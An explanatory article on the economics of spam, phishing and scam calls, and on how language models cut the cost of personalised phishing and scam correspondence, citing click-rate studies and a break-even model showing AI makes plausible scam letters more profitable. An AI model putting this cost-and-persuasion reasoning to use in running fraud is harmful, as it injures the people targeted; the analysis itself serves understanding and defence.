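# AI-generated spam and why people stop answering calls and email from strangers

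## Open channels, unsolicited messages and spam

Telephone and email are open channels, meaning that anyone who has a person's number or address can contact them without asking first. The first call or message from a sender the recipient does not yet know is a first contact. Job offers and press enquiries arrive as first contacts. So does most spam, which consists of unsolicited calls or messages sent in bulk to sell something or to defraud, regardless of whether the recipients want them. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write these messages and, with a synthetic voice, hold phone conversations too. Some people respond by no longer answering strangers.

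### What makes a channel open

Phone calls and emails can reach people who haven't asked for them, whereas people see a web page only if they visit it. Internet calls work the same way as phone calls. *Requirements for Consent-Based Communications in the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP)* (2006), a paper from the IETF, the body that writes the internet's technical standards, notes that SIP, a common method of setting up internet calls, delivers them without the recipient's explicit consent.

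*An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) describes the media prone to spam. In these media, senders and recipients are of many types and care whom they deal with, and every endpoint has its own address. Sending costs very little, a new identity costs almost nothing, and neither side knows the other's type before first contact. Loder and colleagues also point out that senders decide message by message, while recipients in a fully open channel can decide only whether to use the medium at all.

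How little does sending cost? Rosenberg and Jennings (2008), in *The Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) and Spam*, worked it out for a spammer with a ten-second recorded pitch. Over a leased phone line, at about 1.5 cents a minute, each delivered pitch cost a quarter of a cent. Over a $50-a-month broadband connection the same spammer could complete about three calls a second, which comes to some eight million a month, or roughly 0.0006 cents a call. Small emails could go out twenty times faster still. (Rosenberg and Jennings put the gap between the phone line and the internet call at four orders of magnitude. Their own inputs give a factor of about 400; they seem to have read dollars as cents.)

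These figures are old and rough, and the lowest price applied only to calls that stayed on the internet. Calling an ordinary phone cost between half a cent and three cents a minute. But even at a quarter of a cent per pitch, a caller could reach a thousand people for $2.50. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, says people get so many unwanted calls partly because it is easy and cheap to call anyone in the world.

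New addresses are also easy to get. One internet domain holds an unlimited supply of them, and free mail services give accounts to practically anybody, so a sender blocked under one address comes back under another. Phone numbers are scarcer, but this helps spammers in a different way. As Rosenberg and Jennings point out, the range of numbers is finite and densely filled, so a machine that dials through it will reach many live phones, even if their owners never published their numbers.

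Callers and the people they call know too little about each other. A roofing company does not know whose roof leaks, so it calls every house on the street. The one homeowner with a leak would welcome the call, but cannot tell the roofer from a fraudster before answering.

### How a message reaches a stranger

The sender's mail program passes an email to a server at the sender's provider. That server uses the internet's directory of domain names to find the machine that takes mail for the recipient's domain. It connects to that machine, gives a return address and the recipient's address, and transmits the text. Sometimes the message passes through one or more relay servers on the way. Once the receiving server accepts the message, it has to deliver it or report the failure.

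The basic exchange in the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP) does not verify that the sender is the person the message names. The sender types the "From" line. *Email Security*, a Portland State University course page, attributes this to the protocol's having been standardised in 1982 for a small research network whose users trusted one another. In the published standard, Klensin (2008) acknowledges that "even fairly casual users" can make a message seem to come from somebody else, but considers it largely misguided to stop people from putting another person's address in that line, because they have good reasons to send mail on one another's behalf. Klensin and Murchison (2026) write that the IETF has since become much more sensitive to the need to resist spam, in *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols*, a companion to a successor standard still in draft.

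*Secure Telephone Identity Problem Statement and Requirements* (Peterson, Schulzrinne and Tschofenig, 2014) describes how an internet call enters the phone network. The caller's software sends a request to a voice provider, which attaches the number the call is supposed to come from. A gateway then converts the request into the signals of the older network and fills in the calling number that the recipient's phone will display. The older network had few carriers, and they trusted one another about who was calling, with no cryptographic check. This was reasonable while the carriers were easy to identify and within reach of the law. Then firms that were not traditional carriers, some of them abroad, began passing calls into the network, and phones still displayed whatever number arrived. Some callers fake a number to impersonate a particular person or bank, while others switch between numbers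 to make themselves harder to block or trace.

### What counts as spam

A message is spam if it is both unsolicited and sent in bulk. Spamhaus, an organisation whose main blocklist serves more than three billion internet users by its own count, requires both conditions. An unsolicited message that is not bulk, such as a sales enquiry or a request for work, is normal email. So is a bulk message that its readers signed up for. What the message offers doesn't matter. Spamhaus would list a sender even for offering a free lunch, if the offer went unsolicited to enough people. Rosenberg and Jennings apply the same definition to phone calls, counting attempted calls whether or not anyone answers.

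Others define spam differently. Many large mail providers go by what their users complain about, according to an article on CircleID, an internet-industry site. This spares them from arguing with senders over who gave permission. In the US, the CAN-SPAM Act covers any email whose main purpose is commercial, even a single one, according to the FTC's guide for businesses. But the two-condition definition is more useful for thinking about AI because it includes bulk, which cheap sending makes possible.

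Spam takes people's attention and gives them nothing in return. Advertising that pays for a service also takes attention, but people get the service in exchange, as when commercials fund a free radio station.

Cold calls can be legal and still be spam. The United States keeps a Do Not Call Registry, a list of personal numbers that sales callers must leave alone, but the FTC says the registry's rules do not cover political organisations, charities or telephone surveyors. A political campaign that dials every number in a district is spamming people, even where it breaks no rule. Not all cold calls are spam, however, and an oven seller who rings twenty bakeries is not spamming them.

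Phishing means impersonating someone the recipient trusts in order to get money, passwords or data. A forged bank notice sent to a million addresses is both phishing and spam, but a note to one accountant that pretends to come from their boss is only phishing.

Some shops keep writing to their old customers. Spamhaus counts these mailings as spam if the customers never agreed to them. US law allows the mailings until a customer opts out, and then gives the shop ten business days to stop. Either way, this is the easier problem, because customers know the sender and can block it by name. A shop that wants to keep its customers will go on using the same name.

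Even a good reader seems to have trouble telling spam from legitimate mail by looking at it. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2026) had two language models sort 23,100 emails, most of them machine-written variants of 3,300 real ones, into phishing, spam and valid mail. Given only the subject and body, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled just 33 phishing emails as valid, but it recognised less than 29% of the spam and labelled most of the rest as valid. When it was also given the sender, links and attachment names, it recognised only about 25% of the spam.

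Incorrect labels may explain part of this result, since most of the real emails came from older public collections and at least one label was wrong. But the definition of spam gives reason to expect a similar result even with correct labels. Spam is defined by whether the recipient gave permission and how many other people got the same message, and those facts lie outside the message itself. A phishing email has to contain its lie, so there is something in the text to detect.

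### Hard cases

Spam is sometimes welcome. An engineer might be delighted to get an unsolicited job offer, even if the recruiter sent it to five thousand engineers without much caring who they were. That offer is spam, whereas it would be an ordinary first contact if the recruiter had written because of this engineer's work. Someone who refuses all spam will therefore lose a few messages they would have liked.

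A hospital's call from a withheld number is clearly not spam under the definition, because it concerns one person, who is probably waiting for it, but the patient cannot tell it from a stranger's call. The University Hospitals of Liverpool Group's *telephone consultations* page warns patients that the call will come from an unknown or withheld number. Derbyshire Healthcare NHS Foundation Trust (2023) stopped withholding its number because some patients' phones blocked such calls and other patients did not feel comfortable answering them. The trust now prints its number in the appointment letter so that patients can save it as a contact. Patients who miss a call cannot rely on voicemail, because the trust's staff leave a message only if the patient has agreed to that beforehand.

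When a friend's AI assistant calls to arrange dinner, it dials automatically and speaks in a synthetic voice, so on a literal reading the call is a robocall. It is not spam, since the assistant makes one call, to one person, for a reason that applies to nobody else. If the assistant shows its own number, the call appears to come from a stranger, but showing the friend's number means spoofing it, though with the friend's permission. Peterson and colleagues give older examples of the same thing, such as doctors who call from a mobile but want the patient to see the office number. Any check on callers has to allow such calls.

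The thousand individually written sales emails matter most because a language model can write all of them. Spamhaus words its definition of bulk in two ways, which can give different answers here. The plainer wording requires many messages with "substantively identical content", so it might not cover a thousand different letters. The more technical one depends on whether the recipient's identity and context are irrelevant to the message. An email that opens with the recipient's recent talk is still spam if the same pitch would have gone to anybody, but it is much closer to a sales enquiry if the sender picked out a thousand firms that have the problem the product solves. The second wording seems right, because bulk should refer to how the sender chose the recipients, and identical text was only a sign of that. However, the recipient sees only one email and can't tell how many others were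 sent.

Blocklist operators partly solve this problem by keeping email addresses that they have never given to anyone. They treat any mail sent to those addresses as evidence of a bulk sender, regardless of its content, but ordinary recipients have no such addresses to rely on.

### From blocklist to abandonment

Recipients, and the companies that carry their mail and calls, can respond to spam in several ways. From mildest to strictest:

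1. A blocklist refuses the senders on it and lets everyone else through.
2. A content filter examines each message and sets aside the ones that look like spam.
3. Screening makes an unknown sender give a name, a reason or some other proof before the recipient's phone rings or the message appears.
4. An allowlist, used alone, lets through the senders on it and refuses or silences everyone else.
5. Abandonment means that the recipient stops using the channel for first contact, or stops using it altogether.

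In practice people often combine an allowlist with screening, so that friends get straight through and strangers meet the questions.

The first response is weaker when new identities are easy to get, and the second can't screen a live call because there is no content to examine until somebody answers. People therefore move down the list, but the further they go, the more they ask of strangers they would have wanted to hear from. An allowlist needs some way for two people to make first contact, which Rosenberg and Jennings call the "introduction problem". Without one, Loder and colleagues observe, the sender has to ask for permission outside the medium, often at higher cost. Klensin warned that although the operator of a mail server may refuse mail for any reason that makes sense to the operator, email will no longer reach everybody if too many operators rely on that right.

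Whether moving down this list is a sound response to cheaper spam depends largely, for any one person, on how many strangers are worth hearing from and how much they could lose by answering the wrong one. Even if the choice makes sense for one person, it may not make sense when everybody makes it.

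## Spam as a negative externality

A negative externality is a cost that an activity puts on people who did not agree to it and are not paid for it. Factory smoke is the usual example. Spam is another, because recipients spend time dealing with messages that the sender alone decided to send.

### What a message is worth to each side

Loder and colleagues describe a first contact with four quantities. If the recipient reads the message, it is worth *s* to the sender and *r* to the recipient. Sending it costs the sender *cₛ*, whether or not anyone reads it, and reading it costs the recipient *cᵣ*, mostly in time. The sender knows *s* in advance, but the recipient learns *r* only after spending the time to read.

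The sender gains from a message if *s* is above the sending cost, and the recipient gains if *r* is above the reading cost. This leaves four possibilities:

- **Wanted and sent.** A long-lost friend gets in touch, or a journalist writes with a favourable enquiry. Both sides gain.
- **Wanted but not sent.** The recipient would love some free expert advice, but giving it costs the expert more than the expert would get out of it.
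- **Unwanted and not sent.** An employee's real opinion of the boss does neither of them any good, and reaches the boss only by accident.
- **Unwanted but sent.** Untargeted advertising, propaganda, opinion polls and phishing all benefit the sender at the recipient's expense.

In an open channel only the sender's test counts, so every message with *s* above the sending cost is sent and arrives, regardless of the burden on the recipient. Suppose an email costs a hundredth of a cent to send and takes up 3.5 cents' worth of the recipient's time. An advertiser who expects to earn two hundredths of a cent per email will send it for an expected gain of a hundredth of a cent, while an uninterested recipient loses about 350 times that amount. Finding out who wants the offer would be worthwhile for the advertiser only if it cost less than emailing everybody.

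An unwanted message can still be worth sending if the sender gains more than the recipient loses. The total gain is the sender's net benefit plus the recipient's, (*s* − *cₛ*) + (*r* − *cᵣ*). If a survey answer is worth $2 to a research firm and costs the respondent 50 cents of time, the total gain is about $1.50, even though the respondent would rather have been left alone. A filter that blocked everything the respondent didn't want would lose that $1.50. The firm could in principle pay for the respondent's time, which is the idea behind charging strangers for first contact.

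Even a filter that never made a mistake would keep some wanted messages from being sent. Senders don't know who wants their message, so they pay for every copy they send and earn something only on the copies that get through. If the filter passes one in a hundred, a delivered message has to be worth at least a hundred times the cost of sending one, or no one will send it. At a hundredth of a cent per email, that is only one cent, so the loss is probably small for email, but it would be larger for messages that take a person's time to write.

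Recipients can only keep or leave a fully open channel as a whole. They stay as long as the messages they want, such as those from friends or press enquiries, are worth more in total than the time the rest take up. More spam lowers the average value of a message, even though each wanted message is worth as much as before, and past some point people are better off leaving.

### What email spam cost

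*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates the dollar value of the time people spend on spam email. It starts from 50 billion spam emails a day, of which 1.8% to 3%, or 900 million to 1.5 billion, get past filters into inboxes. At five seconds each, people spend 1.25 to 2.1 million hours a day dealing with them. At $25 an hour, that time is worth $31 million to $52 million a day, or roughly $11 billion to $19 billion a year.

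The economist Joshua Gans discussed the paper at a conference and published his comments in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012). He reports that the paper estimates the cost of users' time at $14 billion and adds about $6.5 billion for business spending on anti-spam technology, for a total of about $20 billion.

By comparison, Rao and Reiley estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about $200 million a year before expenses. So spam costs other people about $100 for every dollar it brings in.

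The journal's abstract gives the $20 billion as the cost to "American firms and consumers", but the body of the article, as quoted in *The economics of spam* (Hern, 2012), gives it as the cost "worldwide". The worldwide reading fits better because the 50 billion emails were going to inboxes everywhere and the revenue is worldwide too, although $25 an hour is then a high value for the average person's time. The revenue figure also varies. Hern and Gans both give about $300 million, which would lower the ratio of cost to revenue to about 67 to 1.

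Rao and Reiley compared spam with other activities that harm bystanders. By Hern's account of their figures, car thieves take in around $1 billion a year and cost society around $10 billion, a cost-to-gain ratio of 10 to 1. Driving costs other people about five cents a mile and brings in about 60 cents, a ratio of about 0.08 to 1. The comparison with theft is loose, because a working paper from a few months earlier, *The Economics of Spam* (Reiley and Rao, 2012), put spam's ratio at only three times that of car theft, which would make theft's ratio about 33 to 1. *The Economics of Spam* also estimated that spam's ratio was at least 100 times that of car pollution, and the later figures make that gap wider.

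A high ratio means that spammers gain very little relative to the damage they do. Driving surely does more damage in total, even though its ratio is lower. If the figures are right, recipients could pay spammers the entire $200 million they take in to stop and still be more than $19 billion better off. They can't do this in practice because there are too many recipients to organise and anyone who wanted a share of the money could start spamming.

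### How few buyers a spammer needs

Spam earns very little per message, but it can keep going if enough messages lead to a sale (or a successful fraud) to cover the sender's costs. The share of messages that must succeed is called the break-even conversion rate, and it equals the cost of one message divided by the profit on one sale. The table shows this rate for a sender who makes $50 on each sale, using rough prices from the 2000s.

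| Medium | Cost per thousand messages | Sales needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Postal advertising | $250 to $1,000 | 1 in 200 to 1 in 50 |
| Recorded phone pitch over a leased line | $2.50 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Spam sent through a rented botnet | about $0.08 | about 1 in 625,000 |

A company that advertises by post loses money unless it reaches people with some interest in what it sells, but a spammer can annoy more than 600,000 people for each buyer and still break even. Anything that makes messages cheaper or more persuasive, as language models may do, lets a sender profit from offers that fewer people want.

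Spammers don't publish their sales, so in 2008 a team of computer scientists measured them from inside a botnet called Storm. Storm's operators passed instructions through relays to the infected machines that sent the spam. The researchers infected eight machines of their own, which Storm used as relays, and rewrote some of the instructions passing through them. People got the same pharmacy spam they would have received anyway, but the links led to a harmless copy of the pharmacy's website that took no payment details. The researchers counted a sale whenever a visitor reached the purchase page, so the number of completed purchases might have been lower.

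Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Rao and Reiley, quotes the results. Storm sent about 345 million of these emails, and about 82 million got past the first blocks. They led to 28 sales, or about one for every 12 million emails sent.

The average order was close to $100, so the 28 sales would have brought in about $2,700 over 26 days. At the going rate of $80 per million emails, a spammer who rented the botnet would have paid over $27,000 to send the spam. The pharmacy would probably have kept half the revenue, leaving the spammer about $50 a sale, so the conversion rate was about twenty times too low for a renter to break even. The researchers' best guess for why the spam continued was that Storm's owners were running the pharmacy campaign themselves and so paid no rent. They also estimated that they had seen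 only about 1.5% of the botnet's activity, so the whole campaign might have earned around $3.5 million a year if it ran continuously.

If 1.8% to 3% of the 345 million emails reached an inbox, and each took five seconds at $25 an hour, they used between $215,000 and $360,000 worth of recipients' time. That is about 80 to 130 times the campaign's revenue, close to Rao and Reiley's ratio. The estimate doesn't independently confirm that ratio, because it uses their assumptions about time and filtering, and they relied on research of this kind for spammers' revenue. This was also only one campaign, and the researchers warned against using its conversion rate for any other. Still, it shows how 28 customers can be enough to keep hundreds of millions of emails going out.

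### Attention as a common resource

Spam also harms other senders, including those the recipient would like to hear from. *Information Congestion* (Anderson and de Palma, 2008) treats a recipient's attention as common property, like a fishing ground open to any boat. Each sender considers its own gain and ignores the attention it takes from other senders.

In their model, all senders pay the same cost to send a message, but some earn more than others if the recipient looks at it. The recipient can't tell the messages apart beforehand, and so picks some at random to open, or answers the phone only some of the time. If *n* messages arrive and the recipient examines *φ* of them, each message has a chance of *φ*/*n*. More senders join in until the last one only just breaks even:

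(*φ*/*n*) × *π*(*n*) = *γ*

Here *γ* is the cost of sending, and *π*(*n*) is what the last sender earns if the recipient examines the message. The recipient keeps examining messages until the effort of examining one more equals the benefit of an average message.

Suppose a recipient opens ten letters, however many arrive, and each opened letter earns its sender $1. If a letter costs ten cents to send, senders will keep joining until 100 letters arrive, because a one-in-ten chance of $1 is worth ten cents. Together they spend $10 to earn $10. If the cost falls to one cent, 1,000 letters arrive, and the senders still make no profit because they again spend $10 to earn $10. If only ten letters had been sent at that price, the recipient would have opened all ten and the senders would have kept $9.90.

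The numbers above hold the recipient's attention fixed, but it can shrink. If the extra senders have worse offers than the existing ones, the average message becomes less worth opening, and the recipient opens fewer. A good sender's message is then less likely to be opened, both because it competes with more messages and because the recipient opens fewer in total.

Anderson and de Palma count four kinds of waste in a crowded channel:

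1. Senders pay for messages that nobody looks at.
2. Recipients spend time on messages they don't want.
3. Recipients miss messages they would have wanted.
4. The senders of those missed messages lose the business.

Anderson and de Palma cite a figure that Americans throw away 46% of their bulk mail unopened, even though the senders paid postage on every piece.

*Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication* (Van Zandt, 2004) models senders who know something about their recipients. When sending is cheap, a roofer writes to everyone, not just the owners of leaky roofs, and other sellers do the same. If sending cost a little more, each seller would drop the people least likely to buy. The roofer would lose some poor prospects but get more attention from good ones, who would receive fewer messages from other sellers. Van Zandt shows that all senders can gain from a tax on messages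 if they know enough about the recipients, or if the revenue is returned to them in equal lump sums. A higher price also shifts the work of sorting messages from recipients to senders, who already know what the messages contain.

Both models suit honest advertising better than fraud. Anderson and de Palma assume that examining a message never leaves the recipient worse off, apart from the effort, because the recipient can ignore the offer. But phishing does leave its victims worse off. They also expect that the senders who earn most are generally the ones whose offers recipients value most, so a higher price drives out the worst messages first. With fraud, a higher price could easily drive out honest senders first, because someone who can steal $10,000 from a single victim can afford to pay more per call than a dentist's office can.

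The same caution applies to what Anderson and de Palma find about people who refuse all sales calls, for example by joining a do-not-call list. In their model, a person opts out when the nuisance of the calls is greater than their benefit to that person. Because people ignore what the callers would have earned, too many opt out from society's point of view. Letting people opt out is still better in the model than banning the calls. It is also better than making everyone put up with them if the nuisance avoided is greater than the business lost. Anderson and de Palma count the caller's profit as a benefit to society. If the caller is a thief, there is no reason to count it, and the argument that too many people opt out fails for those calls.

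### How far to trust the estimates

The cost to users is proportional to the five-second estimate. Gans asked around and thought one second was closer, which would cut the $14 billion to $2.8 billion. If businesses still spend $6.5 billion, the total comes to about $9.3 billion. Spam would still cost other people far more than it earns, though the ratio would fall to less than 50 to 1.

It's also not clear that a second of someone's time has a price, since nobody's pay goes down because they deleted an email. On the other hand, an interruption can waste more than the seconds it lasts if it makes someone lose their train of thought. Rao and Reiley's method values every second at about 0.7 cents, which may be too high for a glance at a subject line and too low for a phone that rings during dinner.

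Older estimates were much less careful. A presentation on the IETF's website puts lost productivity at $1 to $2 per spam message, compared with about 3.5 cents in Rao and Reiley's calculation. At $25 an hour, $1 equals more than two minutes of work, and few people spend that long deleting an email. Rao and Reiley describe their total as more conservative than the $50 billion that other authors often cite.

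Even the number of emails is uncertain. Conversable Economist gives about 100 billion a day, twice the number used in the calculation. If the same share reached inboxes, the cost to users would double.

Gans also doubted the $6.5 billion figure for technology, which is about what the security company Symantec took in each year. Some of what businesses pay security companies is profit, so society loses less than the businesses spend.

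A broader count of spam would raise the estimate. Slawson (2024), in *Political Spam*, points out that Rao and Reiley counted only commercial senders who had no previous relationship with the recipient and offered no way to opt out. This leaves out political fundraising and all unsolicited bulk email with an unsubscribe link, both of which are spam under the two-condition definition. Slawson cites an estimate that someone who gets about 100 emails a day spends about eighteen hours a year sorting through the unwanted ones, time worth $450 at $25 an hour.

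Rao and Reiley list missed messages among the harms of spam, but as Slawson notes, their total leaves out legitimate mail that ends up in the spam folder. It also leaves out the distress that offensive or malicious messages cause. Motherboard's *Spam Is Dead, Long Live Spam* reports a 2011 estimate by Osterman Research that wrongly filtered mail cost US businesses $10 billion in lost productivity. The article expresses suspicion of such numbers from security firms but treats the problem as real, because just over half the messages in one spam folder weren't spam. Most of those were daily-deal adverts, though, which do little harm if missed. If the $10 billion estimate is roughly right, missed mail should be counted alongside wasted time.

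Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) argue that commercial spam, apart from the deceptive and malicious kinds, is simply advertising, and that there is real demand for it. The 28 people who tried to buy from Storm's pharmacy support this, and any benefit to such buyers would offset some of spam's harm. But with one sale per 12 million emails, each buyer would have to value the purchase at thousands of dollars more than its price to make up for everyone else's time.

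Gans's more basic objection was that the $20 billion may be better described as the price of keeping email open to strangers. Rao and Reiley calculated that without anti-spam technology people would get 100 times as much spam, at a cost of over $1 trillion. They cautioned against taking this number literally, since people would have given up on email long before then. Gans therefore argued that if keeping email working takes $8 billion to $20 billion a year, perhaps a closed circle of contacts would be better. To settle this, we would need to know what messages from strangers are worth, but Rao and Reiley estimated only the costs.

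### Newer figures for calls and texts

More recent figures mostly cover calls, texts and stolen money, not the time people spend on spam. Public Interest Network (2025), a group of American consumer and environmental organisations, reports that scam and telemarketing calls in the US rose from 2.14 billion a month in 2024 to 2.56 billion a month in the first nine months of 2025. The numbers come from YouMail, a company that blocks robocalls. CBS News describes the 2025 level as the highest in six years, and reports that automated texts rose from about 7 billion in 2021 to 19 billion in 2024.

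Using Rao and Reiley's method and valuing time at $25 an hour, 2.56 billion calls a month cost about $1.1 billion a year if each takes five seconds, and $6.4 billion if each takes thirty. The texts add about $660 million at five seconds each. These are rough upper estimates of the cost of lost time, because they assume that every call and text disturbs somebody. Phone companies and apps block some of them, and people sleep through others.

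The money that people lose to fraud seems to be a bigger cost. A speaker at a June hearing in the U.S. Congress (2025) put fraud by illegal robocallers at an average of $25 billion a year. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) cites $12.5 billion in reported American losses from all scams in 2024, including $470 million from scams by text. The robocall estimate is twice that total, so it can only be right if most victims never report their losses. That is plausible, but it makes the estimate hard to check.

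The ratio of harm to sender revenue is much lower for fraud than the 100 to 1 for pharmacy spam, because a thief who steals $5,000 gains what the victim loses. Fraud is still no less of a problem, because it can be profitable at a very low success rate. A caller who pays a quarter of a cent per call and steals $5,000 from each victim breaks even with one victim in two million calls, and can afford to bother far more people per success than an honest seller could.

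The same speaker in Congress said that scam calls also make people distrust legitimate ones, and that as more Americans ignore unknown numbers, they miss important calls. The sums above don't include the cost of those missed calls, which would be hard to estimate because a person who doesn't pick up often never learns who was calling or why.

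## What AI changes in the sender's costs

A sender has up to four costs: delivering the message, writing it, learning about the recipient, and dealing with replies. Fraudsters also have the cost of collecting the victim's money without getting caught. AI hardly changes the cost of ordinary bulk email, but it makes personalized messages and long conversations much cheaper.

### Bulk email was already cheap

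At the time of the Storm study, the going rate for a rented botnet was $80 per million emails, or 0.008 cents each, and a language model can't lower that. Writing costs even less per email because everybody gets the same text. If a spammer pays someone $25 for an hour's work on an advert and sends it to a million people, the writing costs 0.0025 cents per email. Free writing would cut the total cost by about a quarter, and by far less in a campaign as large as Storm's.

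Having AI write a separate email to each person would make this kind of spam more expensive. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) estimates that emails written by language models from people's public Instagram posts cost 0.2 to 0.4 cents each, or $2 to $4 per thousand. That is 25 to 50 times what the botnet charged for delivery. The estimate also looks low. The paper's GPT-4 emails averaged about 550 tokens of input and 210 of output (tokens are the word fragments that AI companies charge for), which comes to about 1.2 cents per email at the prices it quotes. GPT-4 is an old model and cheaper ones can do the job, but sending everyone the same advert still costs less.

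### Emails written for one person

Spear phishing is phishing aimed at a particular person. Until recently, somebody had to look that person up and write the email by hand.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI spear phishing in an exercise with about 7,700 recipients at a university. The researchers' software searched the web for each email address, summarised what it found about the owner and used the summary to write a personalised email. It produced 4,010 emails in about 50 hours on a single graphics processor, at a cost of about $120, or just under three cents per email. Writing 100 emails by hand took nearly 12 hours, which at $25 an hour is about $3 per email, a hundred times as much.

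About 3.9% of recipients clicked the link in a generic email, and it made little difference whether a person or a language model had written it. The AI's personalised emails got 10.0% to click, and the handwritten ones got 24.2%. (Only 99 handwritten emails arrived, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 33%.)

Suppose a fraudster has a list of 3,310 people, the number who received the AI's personalised emails. A generic email would bring about 130 clicks for almost no money, AI emails about 330 clicks for $100, and handwritten emails about 800 clicks for $10,000. Without AI, each extra click from personalising costs about $15, so personalising makes sense only if a click is worth more than that, whereas AI lowers the cost to about 50 cents. Writing by hand still gets the most clicks, but each click beyond the AI total costs about $21, so it pays only for quite valuable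 targets.

These click rates depend on the conditions of the exercise. The university exempted the researchers' server from its spam filter, which helped the emails arrive. It had also sent everyone training material a week before the first phishing email, which presumably made them more careful. The software used fairly small, freely available models and did worst with the people it had most information about, apparently because it wrote less accurately when it had many facts to choose from. A stronger model might do better with those people.

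*Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher click rates among 101 people recruited around universities. The click rate was 12% for a generic phishing email, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for AI emails, and 56% for AI emails with some human help. With only about 25 people in each group, the last three results are effectively the same. The participants had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails" and had told the researchers their field and where they worked or studied, which probably explains much of the gap between 54% here and 10% in the larger exercise.

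The models in that test date from 2024. In an earlier test by the same lead author, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), 30% to 44% of people clicked on emails written by GPT-4, compared with 69% to 79% for emails written by experts. AI seems to have caught up with the experts between the two tests, although both tests were small and their participants differed.

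Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues had 70 people rate a selection of messages, rather than sending the AI's emails to the people they were about. On a five-point scale of suspiciousness, the AI's phishing averaged 2.75, real phishing 4.44, and ordinary office emails around 3. So the raters found the AI's phishing about as believable as ordinary office emails. But the messages were meant for somebody else, so the raters couldn't notice if a personal detail was wrong.

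### How much spam AI writes

Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email-security company Barracuda measured how much senders use AI. They examined hundreds of thousands of unwanted and malicious emails that Barracuda detected between February 2022 and April 2025.

Nobody can tell for certain whether a language model wrote a particular email. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the researchers assumed that people had written the emails sent before then. They counted how often each detector wrongly labelled those older emails as AI-written, which showed how far to trust it on newer ones. They also tested the detectors on emails they had generated themselves. All three detectors showed AI use rising steadily after ChatGPT's release, and the researchers based their estimates on the most precise one.

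By April 2025, AI had written at least 51% of the spam, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). The share was 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically poses as a boss or supplier to get a company to transfer money.

The AI emails were more formal than the human ones and had fewer mistakes, but were no more urgent. Some were the same message with a few words changed. Barracuda thinks senders were testing which wording got past filters and drew the most clicks. Wei Hao, the study's lead author, says attackers mostly use AI to improve the quality of their emails and have not changed their strategies (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*).

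Bulk spammers took up AI faster than the fraudsters who write to one accountant at a time. This is the reverse of what the costs would suggest, because AI saves a bulk spammer almost nothing on writing. One likely reason is that a successful business email fraud can bring in so much money that a few dollars' worth of writing time hardly matters. Bulk spammers may want AI because it can turn one advert into many versions, and the cost per email stays tiny if each version goes to thousands of people. Polished English is also more useful to spammers who write English badly, and most of the recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken.

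The 51% is a share of the emails Barracuda caught. If AI helps spam get past filters, the share among the emails it missed would be higher. The figure also doesn't show that AI has increased the amount of spam, since spammers could be sending the same number of emails with better grammar.

Later figures are harder to interpret. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 56 papers on AI-written phishing, cites an industry report in which 82.6% of phishing emails showed signs of AI use. An email could show such signs without a model having written its text, and phishing is a different category from spam, so this figure can't be used to extend Barracuda's trend.

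### Why scammers wrote letters that few people believed

In an advance-fee scam, a stranger offers a share of a fortune and then asks for money to release it. These emails used to be famously hard to believe. In one online collection, 51% of them said the money was in Nigeria and another 34% named another West African country, although most people had learned to associate such stories with fraud. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) asked why scammers who could invent stolen millions and corrupt officials didn't also name a different country.

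Herley's answer is that replies are expensive. The first email costs almost nothing, but everyone who answers takes up the scammer's time, and most of them back out before they pay. Suppose a share *d* of those who reply would end up paying. The scammer makes a net gain of *G* from each of them and loses *C* on each person who backs out. Answering everybody is profitable only if

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

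If one reply in a hundred leads to a payment, for example, *G* has to be more than 99 times *C*. This is the break-even conversion rate applied to replies instead of emails. An absurd letter raises *d*, because anyone who knows the scam or thinks to look it up won't reply. The scammer also loses some possible victims, but saves far more by avoiding wasted correspondence.

The table uses invented numbers to show how this changes when replies become cheap. Each victim brings the scammer a net gain of $2,000. Each person who backs out costs the scammer either $20 in labour or 20 cents in AI charges, enough for about 16 emails at 1.2 cents each.

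| Letter | Replies | Victims | Profit if a doubter costs $20 | Profit if a doubter costs 20 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd | 100 | 5 | $8,100 | $9,981 |
| Plausible | 2,000 | 20 | $400 | $39,604 |

The absurd letter earns about 20 times as much as the plausible one with human labour, but with AI the plausible letter earns four times as much as the absurd one. The plausible letter also draws 20 times as many people into a conversation with a fraudster and creates four times as many victims. If Herley is right, cheap replies should lead scammers to write more believable letters, and people who rely on absurd stories to recognise scams will lose that clue.

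AI would also make this kind of fraud financially less risky. In Herley's example, a scammer has $10,000 and spends $20 on each target, but only one target in a thousand will pay. The scammer has a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim. At 20 cents per target, the same budget covers 50,000 targets and finds about 50 victims on average.

Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which letters succeed. Perhaps there are so many Nigerian letters because beginners copy them, while a few better letters make most of the money. That would undermine Herley's explanation of the old letters, but any scammer who now ignores doubtful prospects to save time could still answer more of them if replying took less time. The cleaner English in Barracuda's sample fits Herley's account, but it could also mean that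 spammers are just correcting their mistakes.

### Conversations that last for weeks

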